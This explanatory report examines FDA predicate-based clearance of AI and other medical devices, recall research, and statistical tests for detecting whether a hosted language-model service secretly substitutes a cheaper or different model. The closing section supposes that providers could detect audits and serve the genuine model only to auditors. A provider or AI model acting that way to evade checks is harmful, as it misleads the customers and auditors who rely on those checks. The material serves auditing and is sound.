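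*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) uses the FDA's public summaries to trace the predicates of 98 tools that help doctors read medical images. OsteoDetect, which looks for broken bones, was the predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms. Transpara then became the predicate for most of the later breast tools of its type and for one prostate tool. In another chain, a tool for breast lesions led to Koios DS for Breast, which reads ultrasound images, and then to EchoGo Pro, which uses ultrasound to look for coronary artery disease. Six of the eight tools in the purely diagnostic category had a different clinical function from the predicate they cited.

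That count compares each device only with its own predicate. A breast tool that cites Transpara counts as a match, even though the chain of predicates for both goes back to a fracture detector. Checking one link at a time therefore misses some of the drift, as does a reviewer who looks only at the predicate.

A wider search by Innolitics, *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?* (2026), found at least 85 AI devices with a predicate for a different part of the body, about one in 15 of those it could compare. Innolitics sells help with clearances and sorted the devices into body regions itself, so each case is worth checking against the FDA's file. One case that holds up is the step from wrist fractures to mammograms, which Youssef and colleagues also found in the FDA's summaries.

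The two sources differ on triage tools such as Viz LVO. Youssef and colleagues traced all 67 of these back to ContaCT and found no mismatches. Innolitics found that Aidoc used a single clearance for head scans as the predicate for tools that look for neck fractures, broken ribs and free gas in the abdomen. The sources seem to disagree about what counts as a device's function. All of these tools do the same thing if their function is to alert a specialist, but a patient with a broken neck needs software trained to find neck fractures.

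If a planned device is too different from any predicate, Innolitics also recommends clearing an intermediate product first and then citing that as the predicate. Its example is Bunkerhill, which went from measuring calcium in the coronary arteries to measuring it in the aortic valve and then the mitral valve. This is a legitimate way to build a product line, and each step may come with good data. But it also means that a company can use two comparisons to clear a device that differs too much from the original predicate to be cleared directly.

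Lefkovich and Rothenberg propose a way to detect drift across many devices at once. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, so if a device's code differs from its ancestors', the type may have changed. They applied the method to the da Vinci Si surgical robot and found evidence of predicate creep. The method needs some care because codes can also change for administrative reasons. Innolitics counted at least 349 citations that cross product codes, and 150 of them came from the FDA moving imaging software to a newer code.

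New generations also arrive quickly. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a team from Harvard, Stanford and other institutions examined the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024. Half of the predicates were less than about 2.2 years old. Of the 141 different predicates, 91 used AI and 137 had themselves come through the 510(k) process. At that pace, a chain would reach its fifth generation in about 11 years. Shapiro counted young predicates as a strength, but they also put more links into the same period, which gives small losses more chances to add up. The team looked back only one generation, so it could not measure how far the devices had drifted.

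### When a new test breaks the chain

None of this shows that the later AI tools are worse than the earlier ones. Defenders of the system can argue that the FDA doesn't rely only on the predicate. Innolitics says that when a device moved to a new part of the body, the agency repeatedly asked for tests of the software's accuracy there. If a company has properly tested its breast tool on mammograms, it hardly matters that an earlier device in its chain of predicates looked for broken wrists.

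This reply works when the test compares the product with something outside the chain, such as biopsy results or independent experts' readings, on patients like those who will use it. The result then doesn't depend on how good the predicate was. The hip makers had no such test, and the mesh makers' strength tests did not cover what went wrong.

Brainomix's test partly meets this standard. The benchmark was neuroradiologists' readings, so errors in Viz LVO or ContaCT could not carry over into the result. But a successor that caught only 86% of strokes could still meet the same goal, a lower confidence limit above 80%, if the company tested it on enough scans. A fixed goal limits the drift, but the limit may be well below the performance of products already on sale.

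A buyer also cannot work out the trend by comparing published results. Feng and colleagues report that ContaCT had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, three to four points below the Brainomix tool's figures. The companies used different scans, so an easier set could account for all of the apparent improvement.

The public file often doesn't contain even that much. Youssef and colleagues studied 98 tools, and the summaries for 56 of them did not explain how the company decided which answers were correct. Of the 168 devices authorized in 2024, only 49 had summaries that reported both sensitivity and specificity. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries show, and those two measures don't suit every device's task. But a buyer who can't see what the test measured can't tell whether it broke the chain of comparisons.

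### A model compared only with the release before it

The same thing can happen within a single AI product, and much faster. Suppose a hospital validates an assistant that flags urgent patient messages and finds that it catches 90% of them. The vendor releases a new version every two months and checks that each one is no more than 2 percentage points worse than the last. After a year, the assistant could have passed all six checks yet catch only 78% of urgent messages, and the hospital would have tested only the first version.

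An average score can hide a decline in the one skill the hospital cares about. A release may be better at summarizing and worse at spotting urgent messages, just as the simulated updates traded sensitivity against specificity. If the vendor looks only at the total, it can approve a long series of such trades. The vendor needs a separate margin for that skill, and it needs to compare each release with both the validated version and the best version since. It must keep the old versions, or at least their answers to a fixed set of messages, or nobody can make these comparisons.

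## What recalls show about devices cleared by comparison

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen argued in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011) that if comparison lets weak devices onto the market, some should later be recalled. They examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered most serious. Eighty of the devices (71%) had a 510(k) clearance, 21 had a PMA, and eight belonged to types that are exempt from review. Healio (2024) reported a similar split among 157 heart and blood vessel devices in Class I recalls between 2013 and 2022, of which 71.3% had a 510(k) clearance and 28.7% a PMA.

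### The missing denominator

These figures cover only recalled devices, and the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it approves through PMA, so they don't show that 510(k) devices fail more often. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted every device cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and checked which had been recalled by the end of 2019.

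| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a Class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

About 97% of the recalled devices had 510(k) clearance, compared with 99% of all the devices. At any given time, a PMA device was 2.7 times as likely as a 510(k) device to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first Class I recall.

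*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* describes an earlier count with the opposite result. Day and colleagues looked at the 20 companies with the most recalls and found recalls for 17.8% of their 510(k) devices and 1.6% of their PMA devices, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Across all companies, they counted 19,139 PMAs over 21 years, or about 900 a year, while Dubin and colleagues counted 31 a year. Dubin and colleagues think several earlier researchers had included PMA supplements, which are applications to change a device that already has a PMA. Counting each change as a separate device makes recalls of PMA devices look rarer.

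Leaving supplements out creates the opposite problem. A company that significantly changes a 510(k) device needs a new clearance, so the changed version counts as another device. A changed PMA device keeps its original number, and the FDA's database lists any later recall under that number, even if the change caused the fault. One PMA entry can therefore cover many versions of a product, each with its own chance of a recall.

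PMA devices are also riskier to begin with. A faulty pacemaker is more likely to need a Class I recall than a faulty thermometer, however well the FDA reviewed each. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through each route, and none of these studies had them. The figures support Shapiro's point that serious recalls of 510(k) devices are rare, but they can't show whether a stricter review would have prevented the ones that happened.

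One of Zuckerman's findings holds up better. Of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices, 13 were in Class III, the high-risk class that Congress meant to go through a PMA. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures for 2003 to 2007, when the FDA cleared 228 Class III submissions through the 510(k) process and roughly 11,900 in the lower classes. High-risk devices therefore made up about 2% of clearances but 16% of the dangerous recalls among cleared devices. The periods don't match exactly, and high-risk devices will always have more dangerous recalls, but these were the devices for which Congress had wanted direct evidence of safety. Zuckerman's team thought a PMA might have revealed some of the problems sooner, though they accepted that the trials might have been too small to do so.

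*Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) covers 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35.2% of them had a serious recall by July 2025. These recalls typically came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the main trials had followed patients for a median of six to nine months. Class I recalls were more common among devices tested without a control group, but most features of the evidence did not predict recalls.

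### Devices whose predicates had recalls

Researchers can also use recalls to test the comparison by checking whether devices do worse when their predicates have problems. JAMA published two such studies on January 10, 2023.

Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used software to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4%) had a Class I or Class II recall. Devices citing three or more predicates with ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.31 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77) than devices whose predicates had none.

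The researchers also expressed the increase as 81.2% of the average recall probability. In its announcement, the University of Minnesota mistakenly described it as 81% relative to devices with no recalled predicate. The error matters little because 93.9% of the devices had no recalled predicate, so their recall rate must have been close to the average.

Only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls. The extra 9.31 percentage points in their recall rate amount to about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Even if the predicates caused the whole difference, banning such filings would have prevented fewer than 1% of the recalls.

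Devices with more predicates of any kind also had slightly more recalls, as did devices whose newest predicate was younger. Faults in a young predicate have had less time to appear, which is a particular concern for AI devices because their predicates are often only a year or two old.

The other study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023), covered only Class I recalls, the most serious kind. It started from 156 devices that had 510(k) clearance and a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those 127 (44.1%) had a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer devices. For 50 of the 104, at least one of those newer devices also had a Class I recall.

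Among devices that had a Class I recall and whose predicates the researchers could identify, 44.1% had predicates with Class I recalls. *2 studies note potential flaws in FDA device approvals*, in Becker's Hospital Review, left out those conditions and reported that more than two in five devices authorized through the 510(k) process had such predicates. About 6% of all devices in Everhart's sample cited a predicate with an ongoing recall, including Class II recalls.

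The 44.1% and the 50 out of 104 both start from devices with recalls, so they don't show whether a recalled predicate raises the risk. To test that, Kadakia and colleagues compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

That is a large difference, but Class I recalls are rare. Dubin and colleagues found that 0.8% of 510(k) devices had one. If the controls' risk were the same, a risk 6.4 times as high would be about 5%, so about 95 of every 100 devices with a recalled predicate would have no Class I recall.

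The timing of recalls also limits what a ban on recalled predicates could do. Only about a quarter of the predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. In the other cases, neither the manufacturer nor the FDA could have known about the recall when choosing or accepting the predicate.

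### Other reasons for a recall

A device and its predicate may both be recalled because they share a faulty design. But if one company made both, as DePuy did with its ASR hips, they may also share a factory, suppliers and a complaints department. The company's practices could then lead to recalls of both devices even if the designs were sound.

A company that looks hard for faults will also find more of them. The GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) covers 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and manufacturers identified the problem themselves in 96% of them. The FDA ordered none of these recalls and last ordered one in 1992. In 2023, an FDA inspector visited the maker of a warming blanket for hypothermia patients and found that the blanket had burned people's skin. The law required the company to report the burns, but it had not done so and had no proper procedure for it. The problem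 did not appear in the recall record until the company started a recall in December 2024.

Many recalls have nothing to do with design. In one of the GAO's examples, makers had packed hip, knee and ankle implants in defective bags that let in oxygen, which could make the parts wear faster. Packaging errors caused 33% of orthopedic recalls from 2015 to 2019, manufacturing errors 24% and design flaws 24%, according to *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices*. A recall for defective bags is no reason to distrust another company's implant of the same shape.

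A fault can also come from a change made after the original review. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, each additional PMA supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall at any given time. This doesn't prove the changes caused the recalls, since companies may also change a device because it has problems.

An "ongoing" recall, the kind that Everhart and colleagues counted, also doesn't always mean that a problem remains unsolved. A recall stays open until the FDA agrees that the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the device. The GAO found that the FDA was missing its three-month goal for closing recalls because it lacked staff. If the FDA was also slow before 2018, some of the predicates with ongoing recalls had already been fixed.

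Everhart's team may also have misidentified some predicates. A letter in JAMA, *Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (2023), pointed out that the analysis relied on an algorithm to extract them. Random mistakes would usually make a real link look weaker. But if the algorithm mistook other devices named in a document for predicates, some devices would seem to have more predicates than they did, which matters for a finding about devices with three or more. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* describes a newer method that agreed with an existing data set on the main predicate 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how accurately the method identifies additional predicates.

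Recalls also understate or miss some of the worst problems. Dubin and colleagues point out that the ASR hip, which had a Class II recall, did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler that the FDA cleared the same year and that had a Class I recall. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, after safety concerns, but there was no formal recall. Power morcellators, tools that cut up tissue during keyhole surgery, were not formally recalled either after reports that they could spread cancerous cells inside the abdomen.

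These objections weaken the case that recalled predicates cause later recalls, but they don't fully explain a sixfold difference in Class I recalls. Defective bags and minor corrections are less likely to lead to a Class I recall, and matching should have removed some of the difference between risky and safe types of device. Shared design faults probably explain part of the sixfold difference, though nobody has measured how much.

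### The FDA's draft advice on predicates

In September 2023, eight months after the JAMA studies, the FDA published draft guidance on choosing a predicate. It had been considering changes since 2018, when it proposed naming devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. Commenters objected that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, and the FDA agreed that age alone was a poor guide.

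The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) recommends choosing a predicate that was cleared using well-established test methods and still performs as safely as expected. The predicate should also have no design-related recall and no unresolved safety problem caused by its design or the way people use it. A company choosing a predicate for an infusion pump, for example, should search the FDA's injury reports and avoid any candidate with many reports of battery failures that seriously hurt people.

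A company with no better predicate can still use a flawed one, but should explain how the new device avoids the known problem. The FDA also wants a summary of this reasoning in the public file. Buyers could then see why the company chose its predicate. The files for most devices don't show this.

The advice is not binding and does not change the legal test for equivalence. BioWorld, in *FDA drops three draft guidances for 510ks*, predicted that industry might see the advice as an attempt to limit which predicates companies can use. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, told Fierce Biotech that solving the problem would take an act of Congress.

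Three years later, the guidance was still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists it under "Under Construction", separately from the guidance the agency plans to publish. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a running list of device announcements, shows no final version between late May and late September. It includes a September 16 notice about exemption from the 510(k) requirement for radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages, a group that includes Viz LVO and the Brainomix tool. If the FDA exempts a type of software, later products of that type can go on sale without a predicate or a public summary, which would leave buyers even less to check.

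### Recalls of AI devices

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024 and found recalls for 43 (4.8%). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 devices against the recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 (6.3%).

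Both shares are lower than the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found for 510(k) devices of all kinds. That doesn't show that AI devices are safer, because most of them are newer and have had less time for problems to appear. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls, so their count would miss any faults fixed that way.

In both studies, devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to have a recall. Windecker and colleagues found that 13 of the 505 devices whose public summaries reported a clinical performance study had a recall (2.6%). The share was 7.8% for the 218 devices whose summaries said there had been no such study, and 7.2% for the 180 whose summaries didn't mention one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation, after adjusting for the type of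 company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

Hardware could explain some of this. In Windecker's data, 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. If makers of devices with hardware report fewer clinical studies than makers of software-only devices, some recalls that seem to come from missing evidence may come from faulty hardware. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware.

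*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did adjust for it, and the link became much weaker. At any given time, devices whose summaries didn't mention a clinical study were 1.39 times as likely to have a recall as devices whose summaries did. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers counted this as evidence of a higher risk because they had set a fairly low threshold, an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical imaging device with no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one.

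The 2026 study agrees with the earlier ones on the direction of the effect but gives much less support for its size. It also isn't an independent check on Windecker's result, because it used the same 903 devices. The study may also have adjusted for too much. Its model included problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale, such as wrong outputs. If poor testing leads to wrong outputs, and wrong outputs lead to recalls, then adjusting for wrong outputs hides part of the effect of poor testing.

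Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for their 60 devices and attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Ren and colleagues classified the problems reported for each device and found that recalls were more common after problems with use, such as people using the software in ways the maker had not expected. Two tools with equal accuracy on the same scans could still differ in how often such problems occur, for example if one has a confusing screen.

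Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead such companies to launch products too early. Larger companies may also sell more units, receive more complaints and have more staff to deal with them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

None of the three studies tested whether AI devices with recalled predicates are recalled more often. The JAMA findings come from 510(k) devices of all kinds, and it is unclear how far they apply to AI devices.

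### How a buyer can use the recall record

Suppose a hospital considering the Brainomix tool found a recall for Viz LVO, the product the tool supposedly matches. (This recall is invented.) The hospital should first look up the cause. If an update had stopped alerts from reaching doctors' phones, the recall would have little bearing on another company's software. If Viz LVO had missed strokes on scans from a certain type of machine, the Brainomix tool might not have the same fault, because another company built and trained it, but the hospital would know to test it on scans from that type of machine.

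A recall matters more if the two products share components. If a seller says its product is an updated or compressed version of a validated model, or runs on one, the product probably has that model's faults unless the seller has fixed them. The buyer should ask what the seller changed and request test results on the cases the validated model got wrong, much as the FDA, in draft advice, asks companies to explain how a new device avoids its predicate's known problems.

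Many of the predicates in Kadakia's study were recalled only after the FDA had cleared the next device, so a check at the time of purchase will miss these recalls. A device normally keeps its clearance if its predicate is recalled, as those based on the ProteGen sling did. The European rules for AI models, by contrast, address references that lose their status. A buyer can ask the seller to report any recall of the reference product or serious fault in it throughout the contract.

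A record with no recalls is harder to interpret. It is mildly reassuring for a product that many hospitals have used for years and whose maker investigates complaints, but it means almost nothing for a tool that went on sale six months ago. Even a long record without recalls doesn't show that a product works, since a useless but harmless device is rarely recalled.

Outside medicine, most AI products have no recall system. If a company discovers that its hosted chatbot gives dangerous advice, it can fix the model without leaving a public record. So a lack of recalls is not evidence that such a model is safe, and a buyer would have to ask the company for a list of incidents and fixes.

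## Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Hosted models have no public record of changes, so customers have to test a model to find out whether it is still the one that was validated. They can often do this on their own with a few hundred requests and a trusted source of the model's answers for comparison. The tests have improved quickly since 2024, but they show only that two services behave differently, and finding out why usually requires the provider's help.

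### Why a provider might serve something else

Large language models need expensive chips. A provider can cut costs by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights less precisely, for example in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16 or 32. The quantized model takes up less memory, often runs faster, and keeps much of the original's ability. A provider can also send requests to a smaller model from the same family. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also mentions more innocent reasons, such as rerouting requests when one model is overloaded. In each case, the customer pays for one model and gets another, which is called model substitution.

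Many customers buy through resellers, and any company in the chain could substitute a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which compares an endpoint's answers to set questions with those of known models, and 11 failed. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and one of the two sellers was charging OpenAI's full price.

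Asking the endpoint which model it runs doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family or developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction usually made a model give another company's name.

### Comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy

A language model's answers vary by chance, so one odd answer doesn't show that a service is running a different model from the one it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

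The auditor first chooses some prompts, ideally similar to the buyer's own work. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. The auditor then sends every prompt several times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, using the same settings. For an open-weight model, the trusted copy can be the developer's published weights running on the auditor's own machine. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the auditor collects 250 answers from each source.

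The next step is to measure how far apart the two sets are, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. This needs a kernel, a rule for scoring how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues used a simple one that lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The distance is then

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

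Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the endpoint. If an answer from one source matches an answer from the other at only 9 positions on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, this cross-source average would also be about 12, and the distance would be close to zero.

Chance alone will produce some distance, so the auditor has to find out how much. If the sources are the same, it makes no difference which one an answer came from. The auditor can therefore shuffle the answers to each prompt between the two sets, recalculate the distance, and repeat this 1,000 times. If only four of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.004, and the auditor can reject the idea that the sources are the same. (Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the trusted copy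 instead of shuffling, but found the same pattern both ways.)

With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

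Gao and colleagues then carried out the first large audit of this kind, in the summer of 2024. They tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, all serving versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Since providers commonly use both 16-bit and 32-bit weights, an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed. An audit with one set of prompts cost at most $0.93 per endpoint.

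Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. In the paper's examples, the trusted copy gave varied publication details for a book, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company and says that Together did not see the results before publication.

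These results are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies serve models now. They also don't show that anyone meant to deceive. But only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect a model's answers, so most customers of the failing endpoints had no way of knowing.

### One answer per question

Sending the same question ten times uses up requests and doesn't look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) describes a test that needs only one answer per question from the endpoint and uses questions from real conversations with ChatGPT.

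The auditor asks the endpoint 100 questions once each and has the trusted copy answer each question 100 times. The auditor scores each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to be. For each question, the auditor then finds the position of the endpoint's score among the 100 trusted scores. If the endpoint runs the same model, every position should be equally likely. If the positions bunch together over the 100 questions, the models differ.

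Zhu and colleagues tested cases in which the provider used a substitute model for anywhere from none to all of the requests. Averaged over that range, their method detected a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Gao's test with the same number of requests. Neither method reliably detected the 8-bit version, with average detection rates of 4% to 5%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. An endpoint can therefore pass these tests even if its model has been mildly compressed.

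### How many requests it takes

A provider that replaces the model on only some requests is harder to catch, because most of the answers still come from the named model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) presents IRIS, a method that includes working out in advance how many requests an audit needs. The auditor asks the service for random numbers or short random strings. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way. The auditor collects answers from the claimed model and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to judge how typical an answer is of the claimed model. The researchers call a very untypical answer a "tell".

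Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and *q* the tell rate, which is the chance that an answer from the substitute is a tell. Each request then has a chance of at least ε*q* of producing one. The chance of seeing no tells in *m* requests is at most (1 − ε*q*)^*m*, which is less than e^(−ε*qm*). If the auditor is willing to miss a substitution with probability δ, the number of requests needed is

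*m* = ln(1/δ) / (ε*q*).

For a 5% chance of missing the substitution, the auditor needs about 3.0/(ε*q*) requests, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. If the provider uses the substitute for a tenth of requests and half of the substitute's answers are tells, ε*q* is 0.05 and the auditor needs about 60 requests. If the provider uses it for one request in a hundred, with the same *q*, the auditor needs about 600.

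The formula covers only missed substitutions. The real model will also sometimes give an untypical answer, which causes a false alarm if one tell is enough to fail an endpoint. To keep false alarms at 5% over *m* requests, the real model's tell rate must be no more than 0.05/*m*. For 60 requests, that is one answer in 1,200. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the auditor would need about 3,600 answers from the trusted copy with no tells.

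| Share of requests substituted | Requests to the endpoint | Trusted answers needed without a tell |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 360 |
| One in ten | 60 | 3,600 |
| One in a hundred | 600 | 36,000 |

The table assumes a tell rate of one half. The trusted answers are the larger cost, but the auditor can reuse them for other endpoints that claim to serve the same model.

Sometimes the real model at least occasionally gives every kind of answer that is common from the substitute. The auditor then has to look for a small shift in the average, and the number of requests needed grows with 1/ε², so detecting a substitution rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as many. Zhang, Zhang and Qin's audit of commercial models follows this rule because it allows for the real model sometimes giving answers typical of the substitute. With 80 requests, it caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly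 flagged the real model 1.7% of the time. The 85% detection rate applies to 218 of the 272 pairs of models they tried. They had set aside the other 54 as too hard to tell apart, often because the two models came from the same family. Those are also the pairs that a provider looking for a cheaper, similar model might choose.

### Honest differences that look like substitution

Two providers can serve the same weights and still give different answers. One may use a different temperature (the setting for how random each word choice is), discourage repetition or add its own instructions to every request. Providers rarely document these choices.

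A formatting error can have the same effect. When Zhu and colleagues tested one service's copy of the model Mistral, Gao's test flagged it every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the copy about 21% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), an October paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this problem by using a trusted copy of the model to calculate how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is. Changes in settings tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, whereas a substitute model adds a few very improbable ones. The auditor finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, corrects for it, and counts the answers that are still very improbable. An endpoint fails if it has more of these than the trusted copy produces under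 any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, and the false-alarm rate was no higher than 6.9% on any of them. When a tenth of 200 requests were substituted, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the researchers set the same allowance for honest differences in Gao's and Zhu's tests, neither detected a 10% substitution at all. The company was comparing its own method with versions of its rivals' tests that it had adapted itself, but it is plausible that a test detects less substitution when it tolerates more honest variation.

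Even this method almost completely missed one realistic swap, in which the researchers mixed in answers from the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with ordinary user settings. It caught none of these swaps when 10% of the answers were replaced, and only 7% of them when 25% were replaced.

A failed test is a reason to ask the provider questions, and a larger share of failures are false alarms when substitution is rare. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked their fingerprinting tool on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutions. If one endpoint in ten were substituted, more than a fifth of those it flagged would be honest. Some of its results are also hard to believe. The two endpoints sold as GPT-5 that it identified as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a competition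 mathematics test, which is surprisingly good for such a small model. The tool may have been wrong, or the sellers may have used more than one model.

### When there is no trusted copy

Buyers can't run a closed model themselves, but they can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, did this in October for relay services, which pass customers' requests on to other companies. They repeatedly asked both endpoints to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors, and compared how often each option came up. They tested 16 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, treating each in turn as the advertised model and the others as possible substitutes. With 250 requests, the method detected complete substitutions at a high rate, and an audit cost between $0.003 and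 $0.048 for the four models they priced. For some models, though, a small change in settings could make an endpoint fail the test even when it was serving the right model.

This kind of test shows whether a reseller's model matches the developer's, but it can't help a customer who buys directly from the developer. That customer can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. A hospital committee that validates an assistant in March could save several answers to each of a few dozen prompts, send the prompts again in April and run Gao's test on the two sets. If the answers have shifted, the March results may no longer apply, even if the committee can't tell whether the developer changed the weights or a hidden instruction.

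Another approach is to compare an endpoint with many known models and see which one it resembles. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested 165 models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Each model got ten tasks, each in four languages, that called for one-word answers, such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". The total cost was about $34. On a distance scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (no overlap), two halves of one model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, and the answers of two different models were typically 0.463 apart.

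One of the 165 was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own proprietary model. Its distance from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was 0.141, so the test could not tell the two apart. Bruckner also tested Cogito v2.1, which its developer made by training a DeepSeek model further. Its distance from the nearest DeepSeek model was 0.268. If Writer did train Qwen further, that training changed these answers much less than Cogito's did.

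That is strong evidence that the two endpoints behaved alike when Bruckner tested them in July, but it doesn't show what agreement or process lay behind the match. Building on an open-weight model is common and usually legitimate. Bruckner presents his findings as statistical differences and similarities, not accusations, and did not contact the companies before publishing. The match still matters to buyers, because if Palmyra X5 and Qwen3-235B are the same model, using both won't provide two independent opinions.

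The method can also miss a family relationship. Nvidia based one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. A fingerprint therefore can't reliably confirm or refute a seller's claim that a product derives from a validated model, because further training may have changed the answer patterns that the test measures.

### Providers that treat audits differently

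All of these tests rely on the auditor getting the same service as other customers. A provider that recognized an audit could give the auditor the real model and other customers a cheaper one. Published benchmark questions are the easiest to recognize, so a good score on a well-known benchmark is weak evidence of what other customers get. Audits that use ordinary questions, mixed with normal work and repeated over time, are harder to single out. Zhu and colleagues designed their test with this in mind, but they had not tried it against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Passing one audit also doesn't show which model the provider will run next month.

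### What hardware attestation proves

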